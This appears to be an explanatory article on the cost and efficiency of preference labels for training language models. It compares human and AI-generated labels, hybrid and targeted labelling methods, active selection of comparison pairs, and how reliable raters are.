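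In the synthetic data, AI wrote the prompts and responses as well as labelling them. An 8-billion-parameter model took on a randomly chosen persona to write the user's message or forum post, then wrote two candidate responses. A 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times, and the majority judgement became the label. The human data came from existing datasets, which the researchers priced at $1.30 per example.

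| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. More data could also make a model worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking that share as a cheap warning sign, since measuring it doesn't require a judge. They think the improvement levelled off because the data came from too narrow a source, with one small model writing every example and one model judging them all.

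By contrast, spending up to $1,000 on human data from HelpSteer3, where trained annotators compared assistant responses, barely changed the models' performance. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. At every budget where the team tested both sources, synthetic data did at least as well as human data.

On summarisation, human data did not catch up with synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate was 41% before training, 20% after 230 human examples and 28% after 769. It took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover its original win rate, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 53%. Banerjee and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a small training set disrupts a model's existing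 skill before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models could barely summarise at the start, so they had little skill to disrupt.

### Why a 90/10 split is mostly synthetic

A developer might hope to combine the fast start of synthetic data with the higher ceiling of human data by splitting the budget. The price ratio makes this harder than it sounds. With human examples 130 times as expensive,

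synthetic examples per human example = (synthetic share of budget / human share of budget) × 130

Spending 90% of the budget on people and 10% on AI gives (0.1 / 0.9) × 130, or 14.4, synthetic examples for every human one. With $13,000, people would supply 9,000 examples and the AI 130,000, which is more than the roughly 105,000 left in the team's synthetic helpfulness dataset after filtering. The ratio falls to 6.8 at a 95/5 split, and to 1.3 only at 99/1.

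The researchers trained models on label mixtures from 95/5 to 99/1 at a budget of $13,000. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of human-only and AI-only labels, and some did worse than both. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% for every mixture. The only partial exception was Qwen on helpfulness. One of its two training runs slightly beat the best human-only result at some splits, but the average of the two runs did not.

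Dilution, the researchers' tentative explanation, does not seem sufficient. Even the 99/1 mixture contains $130 of synthetic data, and $100 of synthetic data alone produced most of the improvement in summarisation. Adding thousands of human examples must have made the result worse. The summary lengths suggest that the two sources conflict. Models trained on synthetic data wrote 92 tokens on average and those trained on human data wrote 213, but those trained on mixtures wrote only 37.

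### Human data that made models worse

All three models scored below their untrained baseline on helpfulness after training on one human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Its preferences come from Reddit scores, not hired raters. A comment counts as the better response if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post.

Banerjee and colleagues give three likely reasons for the failure. Reddit scores reflect humour, visibility and community habits as well as helpfulness. The responses are forum comments, so a model that imitates them stops sounding like an assistant. Models trained on this data also wrote answers of very uneven length, which suggests that the examples had no consistent style. The team tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, only pairs where one score was more than double the other, and only one pair per post, but none of these filters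 closed the gap.

Matching the subject matter was not enough either. Anthropic's helpfulness data came from the same source as the test prompts, yet models trained on it did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3. The $1.30 overstates the cost of a public dataset for developers who already have access to it, since they pay almost nothing. Even so, the Reddit data would not have been worth buying at any price.

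### How far the fixed-budget result extends

The price of $1.30 per human example is an estimate, and the conclusion depends on it more than the researchers' check suggests. They varied the price from $1.00 to $1.60, and the results changed little. But at Liu and colleagues' lowest price of $0.10, the 10,000 human examples would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. Human data would then beat synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models at the largest budget where both were available. The summarisation result would not change, because human data fell short there at any price.

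The choice of generator limits the result in the other direction, because an 8-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the ones developers can rent, and a stronger one might raise the ceiling for synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues also trained only small models, using a method that updates a small set of added parameters.

The helpfulness test may also have favoured synthetic data. The generator was given a sample conversation from Anthropic's dataset as a guide to style and length, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. An LLM judge scored the answers and may be biased towards text written by other language models, although it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

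### Predicting which mixture will work

Banerjee's mixtures divided the money without regard to which comparisons people should judge. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a method based on the idea that people and language models make mistakes on different items. It looks for the division of items between them that will produce the best reward model.

The team built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 had labelled, so they could assemble many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels. They trained a reward model on each mixture and recorded its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Then they fitted a regression that predicts the score from how many items of each type, such as long prompts or pairs of very similar responses, used human labels. They used the regression to evaluate new mixtures without training more reward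 models, and picked the mixture with the highest predicted score.

The regression is quadratic, so it can capture a point beyond which more human labels do harm. Suppose the predicted score is

70 + 0.8x − 0.04x²

where x is the number of complex prompts sent to people, in hundreds. (The numbers are invented.) The score peaks at 74 when people label 1,000 of these prompts. With 1,500 it falls to 73, because the additional items are ones that the AI would have labelled better.

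On MultiPref, a reward model trained on the best mixture, with human labels for about 37% of the items, beat one trained entirely on human labels. The method also beat using only human labels on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with a moderate safety concern or a moderately complex request. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

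Developing the prediction formula with human labels for 10,000 comparisons costs $13,000 at $1.30 each, not counting the cost of training the reward models. If the formula then saves 63% of the human labels on new data, or about $0.82 per item, the developer needs roughly 16,000 new items to recover the labelling cost. The pilot labels can also be used as training data, which reduces the number of new items needed to break even.

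RewardBench is a weak measure of success, though. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better scores on newer tests.

### Sending the AI's likely errors to people

A developer can save more by finding the items that the AI has probably mislabelled. CoAnnotating did this for text classification by sending people the items on which ChatGPT's answers varied. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead used a reward model to find suspicious labels among comparisons. Their method works in rounds:

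1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every comparison, using a description of the task and the developer's criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer calculates the reward of the response that the AI preferred minus the reward of the one it rejected, and sorts the pairs by this margin.
4. Pairs with a large positive margin keep their labels. Pairs with a strongly negative margin have their labels reversed without asking anyone. People judge the doubtful pairs that come next, starting with the most negative.
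5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, then sorts the pairs again.

A reward model can contradict some of the labels it learned from because it has to fit one scoring rule to all of them. It learns the patterns that most labels share, and a label that breaks the pattern ends up with a small or negative margin.

The method sets its boundaries from the shape of the sorted margins, which drop sharply at both ends and flatten in the middle. Suppose the steep part at the top ends at a margin of 2.5. A pair with a margin of 3 then keeps its label. The boundary for reversing labels is the negative of the same number, −2.5, so the method reverses the label of a pair at −3.2 and sends a pair at −1.5 to a person. It leaves a pair at 0.4 out of early training sets, because the label is little better than a guess, and adds it later when the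 reward model is more reliable.

Two adjustments were essential. Each human label appears four times in the training set so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it, and the early rounds exclude many of the examples whose AI labels are uncertain. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 75.0% to 87.7% with these adjustments, but only to 75.8% without them. Repeating the rounds with no human labels gave 75.7%.

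The full method raised accuracy on this dataset from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the comparisons. On summaries, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. At $1.30 each, human labels for 6% of the first dataset's 161,000 comparisons cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them. Xu and colleagues kept the human share down by running the rounds on a random quarter of the data and then using the final reward model to label the rest.

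Sending people the same number of randomly chosen items helped very little. Per human label, targeting raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on the first dataset and 5.3 times as much on summaries. Random selection is weak because it finds few errors. If the AI mislabels a quarter of the pairs, a random 6% contains errors amounting to only 1.5% of the dataset. Targeting raised accuracy by 15 points, although human labels for 6% of the data could directly correct at most 6% of it. The rest of the gain must come from the reward model applying what it learned to similar pairs, and from the labels that the method reversed automatically.

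Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with a supervised baseline on 4,000 prompts.

| Labels | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the advantage of targeted labels over all-human labels is only about two standard errors on each task. The advantage over AI labels alone is much more certain on dialogue.

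The "human" labels in these experiments were unusually clean. Xu and colleagues took them from the published datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed every label that the reward model contradicted, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because the original labels contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the reversed labels did improve. But the reversal also ensured that a reward model could predict the labels treated as correct. Real raters would make errors on the difficult pairs that the method sends them, and the fourfold repetition would strengthen those errors. A developer will probably need more than 6%, or several raters per selected pair.

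The method is also better at finding scattered errors than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the mislabelled pairs will have large positive margins. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data. A check that small would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but would probably miss a moderate bias.

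A second language model can look for errors that the first one makes consistently. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the data, another estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the most suspicious items within a fixed budget. The check usually worked best when the two models came from different developers. Step-by-step reasoning helped the second model more than the first. On most datasets, classifiers trained on the resulting labels came within two percentage points of those trained on all-human labels, with up to 90% less human work. The tests covered images, short texts and questions about medical scans, where a label is either right or wrong, so the reduction in work may be smaller for preference comparisons.

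### Using human labels to guide the AI

People can give the AI examples to follow, as well as correcting its labels. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project used a small number of carefully checked human labels to clean up 40 million comparisons from public sources. Language models had written and labelled most of these comparisons.

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair where it chose wrongly or was unsure, they searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. If the probability p that the reward model gave to the correct answer was 0.5 or less, they took eight similar pairs. Otherwise they took 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs by majority vote, with the most similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The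 team did this eight times and collected about a million pairs.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human involvement. The team trained a separate reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a comparison if its original label matched this model's choice and also matched either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. They set the other comparisons aside, but found that many were useful with the label reversed. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

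Filtering mattered far more than the amount of data. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought almost no improvement, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best open 70-billion-parameter one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the language models could have done the filtering alone. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score after the first stage.

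| Filtering | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI and people | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| AI and people, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance accounted for more than half of the improvement from filtering and made the AI's labels more accurate. Language models working alone matched the verified label on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and similar human-labelled examples, these figures rose to 93% and 84%, higher than for people working without AI tools. The examples and the verified labels came from the same raters, so part of this gain may come from the AI learning those raters' habits.

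People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which is under 2% of the 26 million in the final set. The figure may be much lower, since at the team's reported weekly pace the total would be only about 100,000, or 0.4%.

Human labels can be a small share of all labels but a large share of the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest planning with assumed prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for a comparison that passes through the automatic filter. At these prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided labels and 1.5 million filtered comparisons. People would label about 3% of the items and receive half the money. Liu and colleagues recommend stopping when another million comparisons adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average score.

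### Why mixing failed and targeting worked

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that developers do better with a single source of labels, but the three targeted methods all worked better with a combination of human and AI labels than with AI labels alone. The share of human labels they needed varies widely. The last two columns apply the $1.30 price to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons and list what that figure leaves out.

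| Method | Human share | Human labels for 100,000 items | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPER | about 37% | $48,100 | a pilot set with both kinds of label |
| RLTHF | 6% to 7% | $7,800 to $9,100 | a new reward model every round |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | under 2% | under $2,600 | slower labelling, with search and AI tools |
| People only | 100% | $130,000 | none |

These shares can't be used to rank the methods, because each team used different data and a different standard of success. The targeted methods also used human labels differently from Banerjee's mixtures, in which people and the AI labelled different prompts and responses and the developer combined the two sets. In HyPER and RLTHF, people and the AI worked on the same set of responses, so a human label replaced a particular AI label. In Skywork-Reward-V2, each human label also influenced how the AI labelled or filtered many other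 comparisons.

Xu's results with random selection help to separate these explanations. Adding human labels at random to GPT-4o's labels raised the win rate by 3.3 points on dialogue and 0.6 on summaries, so combining human and AI judgements is probably not the problem in itself. The damage in Banerjee's experiment more likely came from combining two styles of response, which the models were then trained to imitate during supervised fine-tuning. In Xu's experiment, targeting added a further 5.6 points on dialogue and 2.5 on summaries. A conclusive test would compare proportional and targeted division using the same responses, raters and budget.

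Both sets of results support starting with AI labels and spending the human budget on specific weaknesses. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of targeted human data might raise the performance ceiling of synthetic data more cheaply than proportional mixing. The right share of human labels has probably changed since these experiments, most of which used AI labellers from 2024 and 2025. A stronger labeller makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder for people to spot.

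### Whose preferences a small human budget represents

The targeted methods count every wrong label as equally bad, no matter whom it misrepresents. When users want different things, an AI may predict the majority's labels well and everyone else's poorly, and a high average accuracy will hide this. *Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses this by dividing the budget for human labels among people as well as items.

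A language model reads a written profile of each user, called a persona, and predicts which of two responses that user would prefer. The researchers score how well the labels represent a persona by subtracting the average squared error of these predictions from one. If the model gives a 20% probability that a persona prefers response A, and the persona does prefer A, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Asking the person replaces the prediction with the true answer, which reduces its error to zero.

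The developer doesn't know the true answer before paying for it, so the method estimates the error using other language models. If their average prediction is μ and the original model's is p, the expected error is

μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

With p = 0.2 and μ = 0.9, this is 0.58. If every model predicts 50%, it is 0.25. Asking about a comparison is therefore more useful when the original model makes a confident prediction that the others contradict than when all the predictions are near 50%.

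Two settings then determine whose errors matter most. The developer can give a chosen group extra weight, for example students who want hints rather than answers from a tutoring program. It can also favour whoever the labels currently represent worst. The value of a question is roughly

expected error × group weight × (current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

When ρ is 1, the last factor disappears. When ρ is −5, its exponent is −6, and a question to a persona scoring 0.75 is worth about twice as much as the same question to one scoring 0.90. A persona scoring 0.90 in a group with double weight would then have about the same priority as an ordinary persona scoring 0.75.

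The researchers tested this on simulated personas from several regions, with human labels for 20% of the comparisons and a randomly chosen tenth of the personas as the priority group. Doubling the group's weight alone raised its score by 9 to 10 percentage points, but used more than a third of the budget and left other personas worse off. Adding the preference for poorly represented personas reduced the gain to about 4 points and limited the drop in the average score across all personas to 0.2 points or less.

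They then trained policies on four of the datasets. With 20% human labels, the policies recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in average score between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels. When people instead labelled the comparisons on which the original model was least certain, the policies recovered 40% to 49%. The priorities made much less difference after training. In the two datasets where the researchers tried four combinations of settings, no score changed by more than 0.13 points. A developer who wants a policy to serve a particular group better may find that training removes most of that group's advantage in the labels.

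In a small test, 13 human raters gave the method's responses an average rank of 2.30 out of four, against 2.31 for a policy trained on all the true labels. However, they ranked that policy first more often (38% of the time against 27%). The raters were judging whether a response suited a written persona, and the true labels were also synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would represent real users.

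The method also assumes that every answer costs the same. The people an AI predicts worst may be hard to recruit, for instance because they speak a less common language. If their answers cost $5 each and other people's cost $1.30, a question to them has to be worth about 3.8 times as much to justify the price. A developer who ignores this will run out of money before reaching 20%.

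## Choosing which comparisons people judge

A developer can generate far more pairs of responses than it can afford to label. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs. Active selection means estimating how much the model would learn from each label and buying only the most useful ones. The developer buys fewer labels but pays for the computing needed to make the estimates.

Suppose random selection needs g times as many labels as active selection to produce an equally good model. If a label costs h and choosing a pair adds c in computing, active selection is cheaper when

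c < (g − 1) × h

If each label costs $1.30, a selection method that halves the number of labels needed can spend up to $1.30 on computing per selected pair before it stops saving money. A method that cuts the number tenfold can spend up to $11.70. If an AI supplies the labels at one cent each, a method that halves the number can spend only up to one cent per selected pair.

### Estimating what a label would teach

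Comparisons are useful to label when the reward model is uncertain about the outcome because it lacks data. Paying raters to judge a comparison the model can already predict is a poor use of money. Some outcomes also stay unpredictable however many labels the developer collects. For example, if two jokes are equally funny, a rater's choice between them is random.

To find them, a developer can train several reward models on the same labels (an ensemble) and see where their predictions differ. Take two pairs with an average predicted probability of 50%. On the first, every model predicts 50%. On the second, half of the models predict 10% and half predict 90%. The first pair is probably a real tie, whereas a label for the second would show which half of the models is wrong. A common measure of this is

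information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

An even chance has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a 90% chance has 0.47 bits. A label for the first pair therefore provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information, and a label for the second provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested this measure on simulated control tasks with error-free labels. The measure beat random selection with all five methods of estimating uncertainty. With two simpler measures, the two best of these methods did no better than random selection.

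### Collecting labels before or during training

The developer also has to decide when to collect labels. In offline collection, people judge only responses from the starting model. In periodic collection, the developer alternates between training and collecting labels on responses from the latest policy. In online collection, the developer updates both the reward model and the policy after every small batch of labels.

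*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online label collection using real raters. When each method used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the two methods tied with 5,000 labels each. Training runs varied a lot, which makes the summarisation result less certain. In the same experiments, raters preferred a policy trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts.

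Online collection also made bad labels harder to catch. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Raters favoured summaries that copied the source, perhaps because copied text is quick to check, and the online policy learned to copy whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the best compromise, since it leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

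### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported saving comes from a Google DeepMind team. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined online collection with active selection. They released the paper in March 2026. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
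2. A reward model with an ensemble of 100 heads scores them. A head is the final part of the network, which outputs the reward. The heads share everything else, so they add less than 5% to its size. Each includes a random part that training never changes, which helps to keep the heads from all giving the same answer.
3. For each of the 120 pairs, every head predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first response. The rater receives the pair on which these probabilities vary most.
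4. The reward model and its heads take a small training step on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy takes small steps using the updated reward model. It learns from the labelled pairs, from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts, and from responses to another 64 prompts that nobody labels.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads differed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most on "positive" and "Neutral.", which give a rater a real choice.

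In step 5, the size and direction of the push on each response depend on

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers it to the other response, and ε is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Without ε, the pushes are +0.1 and −0.1. If ε is 0.02 (an invented value), they become +0.12 and −0.08.

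Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of other text, including text the reward model never scored. Training more slowly or reverting to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave lower win rates.

The algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At $1.30 per label, 20,000 labels cost $26,000 and 200,000 cost $260,000, so the algorithm saves $234,000 before subtracting the cost of the extra computing. At Liu and colleagues' lowest price of $0.10 per label, it saves $18,000 before that cost.

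### How much of the saving would survive real raters

In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback provided all the labels in place of human raters. It sampled each choice using Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same model then calculated the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have scored well.

The simulated rater was also unusually easy to learn from. It applied one fixed standard without fatigue or delay, and its errors followed exactly the formula the learning algorithm assumed. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator was much larger than the policy, its choices were complex enough for the results to carry over to people. Greater complexity makes the choices harder to learn, but it does not reproduce disagreement between raters or the extra time people need to judge difficult pairs.

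The tenfold saving also reflects the whole algorithm, not only how it chooses comparisons. A version that collected labels online but sent the rater two of the 16 responses at random also did much better than offline training. A developer who already collects labels in rounds can therefore expect to save less. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection at two- to fivefold.

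The paper's headline claim, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a and approaches 100% as n grows. If a were 1,000 and b were 0.3, for example, the win rate would be 80% at 20,000 labels and 94% at a million.

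According to the team's curves, a million labels with the new algorithm would match a billion offline labels. When the two curves are set equal, the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of online labels, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of b. This ratio must be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

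The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the estimate of a billion offline labels extrapolates to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. A billion labels would cost $1.3 billion at $1.30 each, which a developer would not otherwise have spent, so the 1,000-fold gain does not measure money saved.

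### Close pairs or clear ones

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) recommend pairs with a small predicted difference in reward. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, which gives 28 pairs per prompt, and predicted the rewards from the policy's own probabilities, as in direct preference optimisation. Training worked best on the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, less well on random pairs, and worst on the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

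The same team tested how to spread a label budget over several rounds. Collecting most of the labels in the early rounds gave the best results, and leaving most for later rounds gave the worst. Early labels probably help more because they influence the responses in every later round. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours close pairs, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous.

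*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models and compared several rules for choosing a pair, including two new ones designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws a random plausible reward for each response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the uncertainty.

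Suppose DeltaUCB is choosing between two pairs. In the first, the predicted rewards are 2 and 0, each uncertain by 0.5, so the gap could be as large as 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. In the second, the predicted rewards are 1 and 0, uncertain by 1.5 and 1 respectively, so the gap could be as large as 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5. DeltaUCB picks the second pair because its largest possible gap is bigger, even though its predicted gap is smaller.

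The researchers used each set of labelled pairs to train a policy by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a reward model. The table shows percentage-point gains over the starting model, averaged across four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
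| DeltaQwen: always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. At $1.30 per pair, the labels would cost at most $13,000 instead of $78,000. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs. An LLM judge supplied all the labels. AlpacaEval 2, one of the four policy benchmarks, also relies on an LLM judge and accounts for much of the gain. On the other three, DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that generating 30 responses per prompt also takes a lot of computing.

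The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Yang's experiment, the policy's predictions were poor, matching the label for only 63% of the pairs with the largest predicted difference and 55% of those with the smallest. A small predicted difference often meant that the policy had not yet learned to tell the responses apart, even though one was clearly better. All eight responses also came from the same model, whereas Melikidze's 30 models ranged from weak to strong, so the large-gap rules could be used to select pairs that really differed in quality.

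### Teaching the reward model or the policy

The response pairs that are best for training a reward model are not necessarily best for training the policy. The clearest example is DeltaQwen, which pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's response as better, so it needs no labels. It produced the best policy in the table but the worst reward model. InfoMax produced a significantly worse policy than random selection. Its reward model scored 1.9 points higher than random selection's, but that difference is just within the noise.

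The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why close pairs are better for training a reward model but much worse for training a policy. If the true difference in reward is 0.2, a rater picks the better response 55% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. A reward model has to learn the size of the difference, and the information a label gives about size is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks the better response. This is 0.25 for the close pair and 0.10 for the clear one. A policy mainly has to learn which response to imitate. The measure used earlier for label accuracy, (2p − 1)², is 0.01 for the close pair and 0.58 for the clear one.

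This is a simplification, since a policy also needs to learn fine distinctions eventually. But it suggests that a developer using direct preference optimisation should look for pairs in which one response is clearly better, while one training a separate reward model needs more varied pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both, so they are reasonable defaults when a developer can draw on many different models.

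A better reward model also may not lead to a better policy. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, some methods produced reward models that predicted preferences much better than others did, but the policies trained on those reward models performed about equally well.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can happen with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If the algorithm has not tried A, it is uncertain how B and C compare with A, and one existing method responds by sampling B and C more often. Raters then keep comparing B with C, which gives no information about A.

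Comparing new responses with those of a fixed, weak model does not solve the problem, because the new response nearly always wins. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove that this avoids the worst delays, though only in a simplified setting without prompts.

### Swiss InfoGain

In a Swiss chess tournament, players with similar scores meet in each round, so few games are wasted on mismatches. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted this system to comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs. After each round it updates the scores and chooses new pairs with the highest value of

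P(A beats B) × P(B beats A)

The product of the two items' probabilities of winning is 0.25 when they are evenly matched and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning. The tournament stops when no informative pairs are left.

In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Randomly chosen pairs, analyzed with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' true values more accurately than Swiss InfoGain did. At $1.30 per comparison, Swiss InfoGain would cost less than $3,250 and random pairs more than $22,750.

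These savings apply to ranking a fixed list. With 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears about 50 times, whereas a response used in RLHF typically appears in one comparison or a few. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to build a better dataset for a reward model, not as a replacement for one. They used simulated judges that followed their own formula for wins and ties. Real raters would have to wait between rounds for new pairs.

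### What selection does to raters

All the savings above assume that labelling a selected comparison costs as much as labelling a random one, and that the labels are equally reliable. Neither assumption is certain when selection favours close pairs.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had previously asked. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but the researchers left slight preferences out of their reward model because they considered them too unreliable.

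If ties are rare, these rates correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 for strong preferences and 0.17 for slight ones. If errors are also independent, a label for a slight preference would be worth about 36% as much as a label for a strong one.

Close pairs probably also take longer to judge, although the direct evidence comes from outside RLHF. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people took longest to decide when they were nearly indifferent between the options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people answered the same moral dilemmas repeatedly. For one dilemma, they took a median of 6 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 8 seconds when they went against it.

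If close pairs of chatbot responses also took a third longer to judge, a $1.30 label would cost $1.73. Because these labels are also less reliable, each unit of information would cost 3.7 times as much as it does for clear pairs. A rule that favours close pairs would need to save more than that in labels to be worthwhile. Rules that favour large gaps should lower the cost of information by giving raters quicker and easier decisions, but experiments with simulated raters cannot measure this advantage.

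Online collection makes the paired responses closer in quality even without active selection. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches, generating responses with newer versions of the model as they became available. Over those batches, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a strong preference fell.

Ensembles tend to disagree about responses unlike those in the training data, and the raters' guidelines are less likely to cover these responses. Raters may then agree with each other less often on the selected pairs, and a developer who checks only those pairs could blame carelessness when the pairs are simply harder to judge. Including some random pairs in every batch gives a stable measure of how well the raters are doing.

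### Results with human labels

Tests with human labels have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each of 4,096 labels, they used a selection rule to pick the comparison estimated to be most informative from 16 candidates. None of the three rules they tried clearly beat random choice.

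They suggest two reasons. The first is that choosing the least predictable comparisons favours pairs on which raters choose almost at random. Ensembles should avoid this, but the second reason is that the models in theirs all came from the same pretrained model and were too similar. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The heads in Asghari's method also share a pretrained model, and only a test with human labels would show whether their fixed random parts solve the problem.

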